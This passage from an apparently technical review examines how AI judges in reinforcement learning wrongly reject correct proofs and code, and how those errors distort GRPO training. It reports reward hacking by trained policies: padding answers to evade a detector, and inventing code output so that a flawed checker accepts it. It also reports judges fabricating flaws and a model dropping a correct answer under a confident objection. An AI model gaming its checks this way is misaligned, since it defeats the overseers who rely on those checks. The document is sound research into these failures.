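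| Flawed | Gives 0 for one real and one invented error | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Flawed | Gives 1 and reports nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct (expert score 1) | Gives 1 and reports nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct | Gives 0.5 for an invented minor error | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct | Gives 0 for an invented fatal error | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For correct proofs, the only change is that a judge now gets no reward, instead of half, for inventing a minor error. Judges may do this fairly often. *PRISM* (2026) tested automated reviewers of scientific papers and found that up to about 16% of the flaws they reported were invented, and that all the invented flaws were minor.

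After the judge trained with the combined reward, the average quality of its analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. Each analysis gets 0, 0.5 or 1, so the share with something wrong must have fallen from 15–30% to 4–8%.

The meta-verifier produced these quality grades, though, and its grades were also part of the reward, so some of the gain could come from the judge learning what the meta-verifier accepts. A judge could also raise its quality grade by reporting fewer defects, but it would then probably have accepted more flawed proofs, making its scores less accurate. Accuracy did not change, which makes this explanation less likely but also gives no evidence that false rejections fell. Shao and colleagues don't report the false rejection rate.

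The judge's mistakes can affect the proof writer's reward in two ways. Later in training, the writer also assesses its own proof, and its reward is 0.76 times the judge's score for the proof plus 0.24 times a grade for the self-assessment. That grade depends on how closely the writer's score matches the judge's. If the writer produces a correct proof and rightly gives it 1, but the judge gives it 0, the writer gets no reward for either the proof or the self-assessment.

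### How a correct proof keeps its label

As the proof writer improved, Shao and colleagues needed labels for new proofs that were hard to check. In the last two rounds of training, they replaced the experts with an automatic procedure:

1. The judge analyses each proof n times.
2. For every analysis that reports a problem, the meta-verifier gives m opinions. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm its findings.
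3. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score.
4. If no analysis contains a confirmed problem, the proof gets 1.
5. In all other cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

Suppose n is 8, m is 5 and k is 2, and one of the eight analyses of a correct proof reports a fatal gap that doesn't exist. If at least three of the five opinions reject the claim, the proof keeps its score of 1. If the meta-verifier wrongly confirms the claim, only one analysis counts as valid and the rule requires two, so the proof leaves the automatic process without a wrong label.

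The protection is strong if the mistakes are independent. If each analysis has a 10% chance of inventing a fatal error, at least one of the eight will do so for 57% of correct proofs. If each opinion then has a 20% chance of wrongly confirming an invented error, a majority of five will confirm it about 6% of the time. A correct proof gets a 0 only if at least two of the eight analyses invent an error that the majority then confirms, which has about a 0.1% chance of happening.

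Kong and colleagues' eight runs of one judge suggested that mistakes are not independent in practice. If 2% of correct proofs use a convention that the judge and the meta-verifier both misread, the procedure will mislabel about that 2%, however many analyses and opinions it collects, and the next judge will be trained on those wrong labels.

Shao and colleagues state that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement but give no figures. Other work suggests the level of agreement depends on the proofs. For *ProofVerifier* (2026), people checked a model's labels on small groups of proofs and agreed with all the labels in one group but only 61% in another.

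The procedure also protects only the labels used to train the judge. While the proof writer is training, its reward comes directly from the judge's score, and the meta-verifier doesn't check the judge's objections to the proofs.

### Matching claims to an expert's notes

It is easier to check a claimed flaw with an expert's notes on the same proof. Kong and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b as their meta-verifier and gave it these notes. A claimed flaw counts as real only if it meets three conditions:

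- It points to a step that the expert marked as wrong.
- Its reason is essentially the same as the expert's.
- The text of the proof supports it.

One of their examples is a faulty proof that the circle has the shortest perimeter of all curves enclosing a given area. The expert noted a fatal error in step 9, which assumes that a shortest curve exists, and a harmless slip in step 5 over the direction of a vector. If a judge claimed that step 9 miscalculated the circle's perimeter, it would have the right step but the wrong reason, so the claim would count as false.

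The meta-verifier agreed with human experts 96.7% of the time, even though the same model was one of the most lenient judges when it assessed proofs without an expert's notes. With the notes, the task is mostly comparison. But the rules treat the notes as complete, so a real flaw that the expert overlooked counts as a false claim if it comes before the first fatal error.

Kong and colleagues also used the meta-verifier's grade as a reward. A judge gets 1 for matching the expert fully, 0.75 for finding the main error with some omissions or minor false claims, 0.5 for rejecting a faulty proof for poor reasons, and 0 for the wrong verdict. A judge that rejects a faulty proof because of an invented flaw therefore still gets 0.5, whereas Shao and colleagues' judge would get 0.

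The rules could also encourage strictness. They treat a proof as correct only if the expert noted no errors, even though the annotation guide says recoverable errors don't necessarily invalidate a proof. A judge that accepts a sound proof with one slip in notation can therefore get 0.

Rewarding the judge's reasons, rather than only its verdict, raised the share of invalid proofs it rejected from 67% to 72%. The false rejection rate hardly changed, at 34.5% and 33.9%. The test had only 94 proofs, so neither difference is certain. But it makes sense that the false rejection rate stayed about the same, because a judge that rejects a valid proof gets 0 under both rewards, whatever reason it gives.

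*R-Align* (2026) applies a similar rule to judges that compare two responses, marking a judge's explanation as incorrect if it contains made-up reasons or conflicts with a human expert's reasons. *Judging the Justification* (2026) proposes a method that does not need expert explanations to check whether a judge's explanation is valid and supports its verdict. Without them, the method is cheaper to use, but the checker can rely only on its own judgement.

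### What critics and judges do in debates

Elasky and colleagues ran debates on 976 programming problems and 120 grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where a program can determine which side is right. The critic was a second copy of the model that proposed the answer, and it could agree with that answer. The judge was a weaker model.

The paper gives the critics' errors as shares of all rounds. The table converts them into more useful rates.

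| Critic | Task | Correct answers it objected to | Wrong answers it endorsed | Share of its objections that were to correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Puzzles | 1% | 22% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Puzzles | 3% | 51% | 8% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Code | 5% | 27% | 15% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Code | 4% | 53% | 17% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 16% | 37% | 33% |

The figures for puzzles rest on one false objection by Gemini and two by Claude. In one of Claude's, the critic worked out the right rule and predicted the same row of the grid as the proposer. It then misread a 6 in the proposer's row as a 7 and called this an illegal colour. The proposer quoted the row again, but the critic repeated the claim.

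False objections were more common for code, and in 65% to 85% of them the critic had traced the program incorrectly. Elasky and colleagues think this is because a wrong trace looks plausible to a reader who doesn't run the program, whereas anyone can test a made-up puzzle rule against several examples.

The judges made similar mistakes. In one round, a program repaired the links in a list after removing some items, and the proposer and critic both correctly considered it sound. The judge rejected it, claiming that when a position was −1 the program would overwrite the last item, since Python treats index −1 as the end of a list. Python does treat −1 that way, but the line just above checks that the position isn't −1. The judge then traced one of the examples twice and got two different outputs, both wrong.

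Claude Opus reviewed the transcripts and found that judges had built an argument for the wrong conclusion in 67% to 100% of their false rejections, depending on the models and format. No human checked these labels, so the percentages are less reliable than the tests that decided which answers were correct.

Compared with "consultancy", in which the proposer defends its answer without a critic, debate reduced false acceptances for three of the five pairs of models, by 7.3, 9.2 and 10.0 percentage points, and left false rejections roughly unchanged. The results differ when the baseline is a judge that sees only the answer, which is closer to how judges usually work in training. Each cell below shows false rejections and then false acceptances, as percentages of all rounds.

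| Proposer and judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 10.8 / 13.3 | 0.8 / 18.3 | 0.0 / 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 21.0 / 16.0 | 2.5 / 27.7 | 0.8 / 18.5 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 4.7 / 17.0 | 3.5 / 16.0 | 3.4 / 8.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b, gpt-oss-20b | 3.7 / 13.0 | 4.6 / 13.5 | 3.4 / 13.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 13.8 / 11.3 | 10.3 / 13.3 | 7.5 / 14.9 |

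About 61% of Claude Opus 4.6's answers were correct. Opus 4.5 wrongly rejected roughly a third of these correct answers when it saw only the answers, but about 1% in a debate. In consultancy, the proposer's defence had already removed most of these errors, so the critic had little left to improve. A critic's opening statement without a defence worked just as well, with false rejections in 0.8% of rounds.

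Elasky and colleagues also found that instructions meant to make a judge careful could backfire. Their prompt told the judge to work through an example itself, distrust the proposer's defence, reject an answer only if it could give an input that makes the program fail, and lean towards accepting when in doubt. In a sample of rounds where the judge overruled two debaters who were both right, it tended to make up the failing input, often through arithmetic errors.

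Without these instructions, Qwen3.5-35B's score for judging answers with no critic rose from 0.66 to 0.75 on a scale that weights correct and incorrect answers equally. The larger Qwen3.5-122B hardly changed, and gpt-oss-20b got worse, partly because more of its verdicts were unreadable. Nobody ran the failing inputs that the judges proposed, so requiring a failing input didn't stop the judges from inventing one.

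### When the checker shares the judge's mistakes

A second model is a useful check only if it rejects the flaws that the first one invents. In Shao and colleagues' system, one model ends up both identifying flaws and checking whether they exist, which makes shared mistakes likely. Using a different model helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

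In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models, even at high reasoning effort, repeated nearly all of the confident errors made by another kind of judge from a different company. The study couldn't determine why, but one possible cause is that all the judges lack the same unstated conventions.

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 wrongly rejected an average of 2.67 out of 11 valid proofs, and that models often mistake harmless specialist notation for an error. A meta-verifier that doesn't know the notation either would probably confirm the objection.

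Models can also abandon a correct answer when a critic confidently objects to it. In one case from *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model correctly answered that a set of points determines 17 circles. A reviewer objected that some of the circles must coincide and cited a theorem about triangles. The model accepted the objection and changed its answer to 7.

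Running code avoids the problem, because the result doesn't depend on any model's judgment. *Veritas* (2026) describes an audit of the programs that grade AI agents. One model reports defects in a grading program, a second tries to refute each report, and a defect counts as confirmed only after a counterexample has been run against the real program. As a control, the auditing model examined a grading program written to be correct and reported no defects. Jin and Chen's filter also relied on running code, in this case the judge's own fix.

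*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) extends the idea to claims that a computer can't always test. A critique counts only if it includes a "witness", such as a counterexample or an internal contradiction, that a checker can confirm within a fixed budget. This leaves the checker less to decide, but if the checker is another language model, it can still make the same mistake as the critic.

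Nie and colleagues deal with shared mistakes by measuring them. Their system rejects a solution only if a separate step confirms a proposed error. They set an explicit limit on false rejections and choose the threshold using solutions already known to be valid. If the proposer and the checker share a misunderstanding that affects those solutions, it shows up as false rejections, and the threshold can allow for it. The method needs valid solutions similar to the ones the judge will evaluate later, and such solutions are scarce for open research problems.

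## Theory of how wrongful rejections change the training signal

Under GRPO, the effect of a wrongful rejection depends on the other rewards in the group.

### One group of eight responses

If four of eight responses to a problem are correct, a perfect judge gives four rewards of 1 and four of 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct response has an advantage of (1 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = +1 and each wrong response has an advantage of −1.

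If the judge invents flaws in two of the correct responses, the mean reward falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to 0.43. The two accepted responses get advantages of +1.73, and the other six get −0.58. Training therefore pushes the policy away from each rejected correct response as strongly as from each wrong one.

| Correct responses accepted | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected | Average over the four correct responses |
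|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 | +0.77 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.58 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +0.38 |
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |

In every row but the last, correct responses still score higher on average than wrong ones, so the policy can learn despite many false rejections. But the difference shrinks, partly because wrong responses get a milder penalty.

A single false rejection does the most harm where the policy is already good. If all eight responses are correct, a perfect judge gives no signal, since every advantage is zero. If the judge rejects one of them, that response gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38, so the policy learns only to avoid a correct response.

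Wrongful rejections do a different kind of harm on hard problems, where they can remove the training signal entirely. If only one response in a group of eight is correct, a perfect judge gives it an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of that size. If the judge rejects it along with the rest, the group gives no signal. This could happen often, since judges rejected 49.0% of the correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest, according to figures that Gupta and Joshi take from Zhou and colleagues. The judge may also accept a wrong response. With a false acceptance rate of 10%, it has a 52% chance of accepting at least one of the seven wrong responses. If it accepts exactly one of them and rejects the correct response, the wrong one gets the +2.65.

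### Why the sign of J decides the direction

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out where many such updates lead if the judge's errors are random. The direction depends on a single number, known as Youden's index:

J = 1 − false rejection rate − false acceptance rate

J is the share of correct responses that the judge accepts minus the share of incorrect responses that it accepts. A perfect judge has a J of 1, a judge that guesses at random has a J of 0, and a judge that accepts a larger share of incorrect responses than of correct ones has a negative J.

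The derivation takes two steps. Let p be the share of the policy's responses to a problem that are correct, with FRR and FAR for the two error rates. The judge accepts a share q of all responses:

q = p × (1 − FRR) + (1 − p) × FAR

In a large group, the mean reward is q and the standard deviation is σ = √(q(1 − q)). Correct responses earn 1 − FRR on average and incorrect ones earn FAR, so their average advantages are (1 − FRR − q) ÷ σ and (FAR − q) ÷ σ. The gap between them is:

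(1 − FRR − FAR) ÷ σ = J ÷ σ

In the worked group with two false rejections, J is 0.5 and σ is 0.43, which gives a gap of about 1.15. That matches the difference between the averages of +0.58 and −0.58.

The second step turns the gap into a change in p. Rad and colleagues treat the policy as a choice between a correct and an incorrect answer, controlled by one adjustable number, the log-odds. An update shifts the log-odds by an amount proportional to p(1 − p) times the gap, and the resulting change in p brings in another factor of p(1 − p). With η for the learning rate:

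Rate of change of p = η × (J ÷ σ) × [p(1 − p)]²

Only J can be negative on the right-hand side. p rises towards 1 if J is positive, drifts without direction if J is zero, and falls towards 0 if J is negative. A problem that the policy never solves stays unsolved whatever the value of J, because p is 0 and there is no correct response to reinforce.

Rad and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed. Gupta and Joshi note that the effect is exactly proportional to J only if the training method doesn't divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does, so the slowdown also depends on how often the policy is right. The table gives the speed of learning when J is 0.5, as a percentage of the speed with a perfect judge, in both columns.

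| Share of responses that are correct | Judge rejects half the correct ones, accepts no wrong ones | Judge accepts half the wrong ones, rejects no correct ones |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 30% |
| 50% | 58% | 58% |
| 90% | 30% | 69% |

False acceptances slow learning most on problems that the policy mostly fails, and false rejections slow it most on problems that the policy mostly solves. Late in training, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/t² without false rejections, where t is the number of steps, but only in proportion to 1/t with them. With false rejections, ten times as many steps therefore cut the error to a tenth instead of a hundredth. This is because GRPO magnifies small differences in reward when rewards hardly vary, as they do for a nearly perfect policy. False rejections make the rewards vary more, which reduces this magnification.

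In theory, a judge with a positive J slows learning without lowering the final accuracy, provided that training is unlimited and there is no KL penalty. This penalty, which is common in practice, discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point. With it, p settles where the effect of the reward balances the effect of the penalty. A smaller J moves that balance point closer to the start, so extra training can't recover the lost accuracy.

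### Rad and colleagues' own experiments

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems with tests. They used groups of eight and no KL penalty. A program ran the tests, then randomly flipped the results at rates they chose. After 1,410 training steps, they measured what share of 594 other problems the model solved on its first attempt, averaged over five runs. Before training, it had solved about 12.8%.

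| J | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 10% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.16% |

The order is as predicted, and even a judge that rejected 70% of the correct programs improved the policy. The size of the collapse in the last row is harder to explain. With a J of −0.1, the theory predicts a slow decline, but the model lost almost all of its ability. Rad and colleagues suggest that as the model got worse, it may have written longer and longer responses until they exceeded the length limit. Such responses automatically got a reward of zero, which would have added false rejections and lowered J further.

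In the two rows with a J of 0.3, the judge with only false acceptances did worse than the judge with only false rejections. Rad and colleagues conclude that false rejections are easier to tolerate, and they cite their result about late training in support, but that result favours the judge with only false acceptances. Their formula for the gap explains the outcome better, because this policy was still failing most problems. On a problem that it solves 13% of the time, the gap is 1.55 with only false rejections and 0.68 with only false acceptances. In groups of eight, the difference narrows to about 0.75 against 0.60, because the judge with only false rejections rejects the entire group 73% of the time. For a policy that solved most of its problems, the same formula would favour the judge with only false acceptances.

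The experiment can't confirm that noise leaves the final accuracy unchanged, because every noisy run was still behind the clean one when training stopped. Gupta and Joshi also list results that J alone doesn't explain. In one, Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% of its rewards were flipped, although J was 0.4. In another, completely random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Researchers still disagree about why, but one possibility is that the model had already seen much of the test.

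### J for real judges

J can be calculated for any judge whose two error rates are known. The table uses rates from the code judges in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* and from the proof judges that Kong and colleagues tested.

| Judge | Material | False rejections | False acceptances | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, verdict only | HumanEval | 26.2% | 2.4% | 0.714 |
| GPT-4o, verdict and explanation | HumanEval | 58.5% | 0.0% | 0.415 |
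| GPT-4o, verdict, explanation and fix | HumanEval | 73.2% | 0.0% | 0.268 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, verdict, explanation and fix | QuixBugs | 77.5% | 30.0% | −0.075 |
| GPT-5.5 (extra-high effort) | University-level proofs | 21.1% | 26.7% | 0.522 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | University-level proofs | 3.6% | 62.1% | 0.343 |

Asking GPT-4o for an explanation lowered its J from 0.71 to about 0.42. According to the formula, if GPT-4o supplied the rewards for a problem that the policy solves half the time, asking it for explanations would slow learning by about 30%. GPT-4o would still train the policy in the right direction under all three prompts.

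Llama's estimated J is below zero, so the theory predicts that training with Llama as the judge would make the policy worse. The evidence that J is negative is weak, because QuixBugs has only 40 pairs of programs. Llama accepted 9 of the correct programs and 12 of the faulty ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A rough 95% interval for J runs from −0.27 to +0.12.

The judge with the fewest false rejections doesn't necessarily give the best signal. Among the proof judges, GPT-5.5 rejects about six times as many valid proofs as Claude Opus 4.8, but its J is higher because it accepts far fewer invalid ones.

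An overall J can also hide problems on which the judge is misleading. GRPO compares responses to the same problem, so the training signal depends on the judge's J on that problem. Zhou and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which equals (1 + J) ÷ 2, by difficulty. The plateau of about 65% on hard mathematics corresponds to a J of about 0.3, and a balanced accuracy below 50% on hard language problems means J is negative there. A judge like this could improve the policy on easy problems while training it in the wrong direction on hard ones.

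### Choosing one answer from many

Developers also use judges without any training, by sampling N responses and returning one that the judge accepts. In this setting false rejections look much less harmful. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, prove a theorem about it. (They call their own training method PRISM, which has nothing to do with the test of automated paper reviewers of that name.) The theorem assumes independent samples and fixed error rates, and it covers two cases:

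- If the judge makes no false rejections but some false acceptances, the chance of returning a correct answer can't rise above p ÷ [p + (1 − p) × FAR], however large N is.
- If the judge makes no false acceptances and accepts at least some correct responses, the chance approaches 100% as N grows.

In the second case, false rejections only mean that the developer must draw more samples. If half the samples are correct and the judge rejects half of the correct ones, it accepts a quarter of all samples. With 8 samples, the chance that it accepts at least one is 90%, compared with 99.6% for a perfect judge. With 16 samples, the flawed judge's chance rises to 99%.

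The theorem leaves out the ordinary case, in which a judge makes both kinds of error. Agrawal and colleagues give the general formula in their proof. As N grows, the chance of returning a correct answer approaches the share of accepted answers that are correct:

Correct share of accepted answers = p × (1 − FRR) ÷ [p × (1 − FRR) + (1 − p) × FAR]

With half the samples correct and a false acceptance rate of 10%, this gives:

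| False rejection rate | Correct share of accepted answers | J |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91% | 0.9 |
| 25% | 88% | 0.65 |
| 50% | 83% | 0.4 |
| 75% | 71% | 0.15 |
| 90% | 50% | 0 |

Once the judge accepts some wrong answers, false rejections also lower the ceiling. They remove correct answers from the accepted pool and leave the wrong ones, and drawing more samples does not change the proportions. At a J of zero, the accepted answers are no better than the policy's unfiltered ones. The effect is larger on hard problems. When only 10% of samples are correct, for example, raising the false rejection rate from 0% to 50% lowers the correct share of accepted answers from 53% to 36%.

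Agrawal and colleagues argue that the same asymmetry holds in training, and they expect false rejections mainly to slow exploration. But choosing among samples only discards a rejected answer, whereas GRPO can make the policy less likely to produce it. Their formula for the best policy under a KL penalty doesn't support the asymmetry either, because it multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor that depends only on the reward. The probability of a wrongly rejected response therefore falls by the same factor as that of a wrong answer.

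### Random and systematic errors

All these results assume that errors are random. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines an error as random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct, and as systematic if it also depends on the problem or the content of the response. A policy can learn to avoid whatever triggers a systematic error, but it can't learn to avoid random ones.

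Invented flaws look systematic. They are more common on hard problems, and most of the code judges' objections fall into a few categories. Moon and colleagues changed verdicts by adding a comment. When Kong and colleagues ran one judge eight times, it rejected nearly the same valid proofs each time.

Errors may also cluster within a group, since its members answer the same problem. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, scored 24,998 groups of eight mathematical answers and found a correlation of 0.53 between errors in the same group. By a standard formula, eight such verdicts carry as much information about the errors as 8 ÷ (1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7 independent ones. However, the checkers were simple rule-based programs, and part of the correlation may come from differences in problem difficulty, so the figure for reasoning judges could be quite different.

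Clustering of the judge's errors changes the signal even when both error rates stay the same. Suppose again that a group has four correct responses and the judge rejects half of all correct work but accepts no wrong answers. If its errors are independent, 88% of such groups contain both accepted and rejected correct responses, and the rejected ones get a penalty. If it always accepts or rejects all four together, half the groups have perfect rewards and half give no signal, so no correct response gets a penalty.

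Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found signs of such an effect when they trained Qwen3 8B on short Python tasks with an error rate of 10%. The model's best score was 0.900 without errors, 0.891 when they flipped the rewards of whole groups, and 0.864 when they flipped those of single responses, though the last result comes from only two runs. Flipping a whole group reverses all its advantages, so with 10% of groups flipped, the average advantage is still 80% of the clean one. Plesner and colleagues also drew new random errors each time a problem came up again, so later passes could undo earlier damage, whereas a judge with a fixed misconception would repeat its mistake.

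A small example shows how such a misconception can defeat J. On some problem, the policy uses valid method A in 30% of its responses and valid method B in another 30%, and it is wrong in the remaining 40%. The judge always accepts A. It always rejects B because it believes in a requirement that the problem doesn't contain, and it accepts 10% of the wrong answers. Its false rejection rate is 50% and its J is 0.4, so the random-error theory predicts steady progress for correct responses of both kinds. The average advantages are in fact:

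| Response | Share of responses | Share accepted | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 30% | 100% | +1.39 |
| Method B | 30% | 0% | −0.72 |
| Wrong answer | 40% | 10% | −0.51 |

Training pushes the policy away from method B harder than from wrong answers. A known correction for noisy rewards doesn't fix this. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* replaces each reward r with (r − FAR) ÷ J. If the errors are random, this gives correct responses an average reward of 1 and wrong ones an average of 0. In this example, method B would get (0 − 0.1) ÷ 0.4 = −0.25, which is still below the average of 0 for wrong answers.

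The policy can still become fully accurate on this problem by using method A, and loses only a second way of solving it. On a problem that only method B can solve, the judge rejects every correct response and accepts a tenth of the wrong ones, so J is −0.1 and training favours the wrong answers.

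## Training runs with judges that reject correct answers

In theory, a policy can learn to avoid whatever triggers a systematic false rejection. To test this, Egashira and colleagues added errors to a perfect checker.

The researchers trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can always check such answers, so the researchers could choose which correct answers to reject and still measure each model's real accuracy. They trained for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, sampling four responses to each of 64 problems per step.

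In some runs the checker rejected 20% or 50% of the correct answers at random. In others it rejected every correct answer with the LaTeX code that opens a displayed formula, which the models often used, or every correct answer without it. For comparison, the researchers also ran checkers that accepted wrong answers. The table gives the percentage accuracy on 500 new problems after training. Before training, Qwen scored 20.6% and OLMo 16.2%.

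| Error built into the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rejects 20% of correct answers at random | 85.3 | 89.2 |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers with the formula code | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Rejects correct answers without the formula code | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
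| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Egashira and colleagues conclude that false rejections delay learning but leave the final performance similar. That is true of Qwen, which never lost more than 1.5 points, but OLMo lost 13.5 points when the checker rejected half of its correct answers at random, and 8.9 points when it rejected correct answers that lacked the formula code. OLMo might have caught up with more training, but the runs ended at 500 steps.

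Part of OLMo's loss may come from the harm false rejections do once a policy is already good. If a policy is 90% accurate and the checker rejects half of all correct answers at random, then in about 57% of groups of four, all four answers are correct but the checker accepts some and rejects others. This can't be the full explanation, though, because Qwen faced nearly the same problem and lost little.

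Systematic false acceptances did much more damage. When the checker accepted near misses, it soon accepted almost every response, which left the policy with no useful signal to learn from. When it accepted any response containing the word "python", the models began to write Python-like code and make up the code's output.

### What the policies learned to avoid

In the most extreme test, the checker rejected every correct answer that a language detector classified as English. The false rejection rate started near 100% but fell quickly as Qwen switched to Chinese and OLMo added repetitive English words to its responses, which the detector then failed to classify as English. Both models then learned the arithmetic, though after a longer delay than under the formatting rule.

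Under GRPO, a few stray answers in Chinese are enough to start such a switch, because when the judge accepts one, training makes that answer more likely and the rest of its group less likely. The switch can't start this way unless the policy produces some answers in Chinese.

Qwen's outputs followed the rule, while OLMo's got around it. Similarly, a policy trained with a judge that has a fixed misconception could add the step the judge wrongly considers necessary, or it could learn phrases that make the judge less likely to object. Either change would lower the measured false rejection rate without making the judge more accurate.

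If a judge rejects every answer in some domain, the policy has no accepted answer to move towards and learns nothing from those problems. Egashira and colleagues argue this but did not test it. Their argument assumes that the judge rejects wrong answers as well as correct ones. If it accepts some wrong answers, training favours those.

Models could easily give up the planted triggers, because they can change their formatting or language without changing their calculations. Some features that judges object to may be more useful. A measure that Egashira and colleagues call conditional advantage could help test this. It is the average advantage that responses containing a trigger would get from a perfect checker, so it is positive if the trigger tends to accompany correct answers.

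They used it only to study false acceptances. The phrase "reason step by" had a conditional advantage of −0.13, and when the checker accepted every response containing it, the policy ended up repeating its instructions and got almost nothing right. The phrase "to the result" had a conditional advantage of +0.27, and rewarding it left the policy at 68%. False rejections should be more dangerous when the penalised feature has a high conditional advantage. For example, a judge that penalises a useful check of an intermediate result would teach the policy to drop something that helps it.

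A judge's other errors matter as well. When Egashira and colleagues combined the rule against English with the rule that accepts "Certainly", OLMo collapsed completely, while Qwen was only delayed, because it answered in Chinese and so didn't write "Certainly".

### Recovering answers that a program rejected

Real checkers' mistakes are less regular. *TinyV* examines a rule-based checker, Prime Verifier. Prime Verifier rejects many correct answers in real training, though it doesn't invent flaws in them.

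A reasoning model answered each of about 250,000 mathematics problems four times. Prime Verifier rejected 226,000 answers that followed the required format, and two language models agreed that 87,000 of these (38.5%) were correct. The researchers checked 200 of the 87,000 by hand and found one mistake. The 38.5% is the share of these rejections that were wrong, although the paper's abstract presents it as a share of all responses. Prime Verifier accepted at most about 780,000 answers, so it must have rejected at least about 10% of the correct ones.

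The rate was higher when the researchers trained models on 5,000 hard problems. On average, 20% of all responses were correct answers that Prime Verifier rejected. Early in training, Prime Verifier rejected every response for 50% of the problems, while the language models did so for 35%. So for 15% of the problems, the policy had found a correct answer but received no signal.

The false rejections remained common throughout training, unlike those in the arithmetic experiments. A plausible reason is that the policy couldn't predict them. In one example, the answer "odd" is marked wrong because the answer key, which the policy doesn't have access to, reads "Any odd number of participants". The flaws a judge invents could be predictable or unpredictable. If the judge applies a fixed rule about what a proof must contain, a policy could learn to work around it, but it probably couldn't learn to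 work around misreadings that differ from one problem to the next.

To recover correct answers that had been rejected, the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, also called TinyV. It receives the question, the answer key and any answer that Prime Verifier has rejected, and outputs "True" or "False". They then trained two policies on problems known to produce false rejections, one with this second check and one without. The table shows the policies' scores in per cent.

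| Policy and reward | HardVerify-Math | MATH | AMC | Olympiad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Prime Verifier only | 58.6 | 72.4 | 44.6 | 31.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | 68.7 | 73.4 | 43.4 | 32.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Prime Verifier only | 62.7 | 79.8 | 48.2 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV | 69.1 | 80.8 | 53.0 | 37.0 |

The large gains are on HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems chosen because their answers are hard to check. Across the other three tests, the average gain was 0.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.6 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The AMC percentages fit a test of 83 questions, so Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain on AMC amounts to four questions. Prime Verifier also marked these three tests, which could hide some of the benefit.

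A variant called TinyV-Think writes an analysis before its verdict. Training with it produced policies about as good as training with TinyV, but took 53.7 hours instead of 18.7. This is a rare comparison of a reasoning and a non-reasoning judge inside a training run, but it provides little evidence about invented flaws. TinyV-Think has the answer key and is given only answers that the program has already rejected. If it invents a flaw, the rejection stands, so it can't add false rejections.

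### Correcting the update

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, by Cai, Wang and colleagues, also uses TinyV for a second check, which the researchers call an appeal. They send a random share q of the rejected answers to TinyV and use the number it overturns to estimate the false rejection rate:

Estimated false rejections = overturned ÷ q

Estimated false rejection rate = estimated false rejections ÷ (estimated false rejections + accepted answers)

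Suppose the program accepts 600 of 1,000 answers and rejects 400. If TinyV reviews 40 of the rejected answers and overturns 6, an estimated 60 of the 400 rejections are false. Assuming every accepted answer is correct, the program rejects an estimated 60 of 660 correct answers, or 9%.

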